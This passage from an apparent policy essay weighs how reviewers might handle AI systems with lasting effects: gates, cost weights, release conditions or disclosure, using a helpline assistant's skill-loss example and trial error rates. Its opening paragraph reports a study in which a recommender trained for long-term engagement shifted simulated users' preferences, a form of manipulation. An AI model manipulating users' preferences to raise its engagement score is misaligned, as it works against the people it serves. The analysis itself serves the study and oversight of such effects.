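Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, and one that considered only the next choice scored 5.71. But when the researchers evaluated users' choices by their initial preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. When they added a training penalty for shifting users' preferences, the long-term system scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by the initial preferences.

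The learned model correctly ranked the penalized system above the ordinary one, but it overestimated the ordinary system's total score as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. A developer could therefore use such a simulation to choose between two designs, but not to check whether a design stays below a fixed limit. Real people are also more complicated than these artificial users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. To predict what happens after withdrawal, the model would also need records of people who had stopped using a recommender, which a developer can get only by running holdouts or withdrawals.

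### Four ways to use the result

Reviewers can use a measured residual effect in four ways. They can block any system whose lasting effect exceeds a limit. They can add the lasting loss to the system's other harms and compare the total with the benefits. They can attach conditions to the release, such as retraining. Or they can require only that the developer disclose the effect.

Suppose the helpline uses the assistant for one year, saving $2,000 per handler, and the handlers then go back to working alone. Afterwards, each point by which a former user falls short of handlers who never used it costs $3 a week in wrong answers and repeated calls. With the gaps from the trial, that is about $450 in the first six months. If the gap then stays at 5 points for the three more years that a typical handler remains in the job, it costs another $2,340, bringing the lasting loss to about $2,800.

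If the rule is a gate that blocks deployment when any significant loss remains at six months, the reviewer rejects the assistant. A gate is simple and hard to dispute, which helps when a developer is pressing for approval. But it doesn't account for benefits, so the reviewer would also have to reject an assistant that saved $10,000 per handler and left the same loss.

A reviewer who uses a weight compares $2,000 with $2,800 and also rejects the assistant. But the refresher course costs $600 per handler, and wrong answers before it takes full effect add about $90. If the helpline buys the course, the assistant is worth $2,000 − $690 = $1,310 per handler, and the reviewer should approve it. The right decision therefore depends on whether anyone will pay for the course, and using a weight does not commit anyone to paying.

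The reviewer can settle that by approving the assistant on the condition that the helpline sets aside $600 per handler before the release and has an exit plan that gives handlers advance notice and sets dates for the course. The money has to be there from the start because a year later the vendor may be out of business or the helpline short of funds. Drug regulators also use conditions. The FDA approved clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that causes a potentially fatal blood disorder in more than 1 percent of patients, but only for patients whom other drugs had not helped.

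If the reviewer requires only disclosure, each helpline decides for itself whether to buy the course. Suppose 40 percent do. The assistant is then worth, on average, 0.4 × 1,310 − 0.6 × 800, or about $40 per handler. Callers suffer much of the harm from wrong answers, so the helpline has less reason to pay for the course. Disclosure works better for a product such as a navigation app, where the person who decides whether to use it would also be the one to lose the skill.

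### False alarms and misses

A trial can miss a real loss or find one that does not exist. The table shows the assistant's value per handler in each case. If the trial misses a loss, the result is the same under every rule, because the reviewer approves the assistant without asking for anything.

| Rule | Real loss, detected | Real loss, missed | No loss, false alarm | No loss, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
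| Gate | $0 | −$800 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Weight, no course | $0 | −$800 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Conditions | $1,310 | −$800 | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| Disclosure only | $40 | −$800 | $1,760 | $2,000 |

A false alarm costs $2,000 per handler under a gate, because the helpline gives up a useful assistant, but only $600 under conditions, for an unnecessary course.

Suppose reviewers assess 100 such assistants, 20 of which leave a real loss. Trials with 80 percent power would detect 16 of the 20 and miss 4. At the usual significance level, they would also wrongly flag 2 of the 80 harmless assistants. The average value per handler would be about $1,530 with a gate, $1,570 with disclosure and $1,770 with conditions, compared with $1,440 if all 100 were released without a trial.

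With conditions, the trial is therefore worth about $330 per handler, or roughly eight weeks of the assistant's benefits. Delaying the release for 18 months to wait for the results would cost far more. Reviewers would do better to run the trial during a limited release and have the helpline set aside the money for retraining until the results are in.

Reviewers can also miss fewer losses by accepting more false alarms. With the same 390 people per arm, allowing false alarms for 10 percent of harmless assistants would cut the share of missed losses from 20 to about 6 percent. Under a gate, this would cost more than it saves, because across the 100 assistants it would keep six more harmless ones off the market, at $2,000 per handler each, to avoid about three misses at $800 each. It would be worthwhile under conditions that require retraining, since the six extra courses cost $600 each and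 each detected loss is worth $2,110 more than a missed one. Reviewers can therefore require retraining on weaker evidence than they would need to block a release.

These results hold only if retraining works and costs no more than about $1,900 per handler. Otherwise, a gate would do better than conditions whenever the loss was real. Misses also matter more when the harm is severe. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeats, but in a trial described by the FDA, they more than doubled the death rate. If a lasting loss of skill among doctors could lead to deaths and no course could restore the skill, reviewers would have good reason to block the system even on fairly weak evidence.
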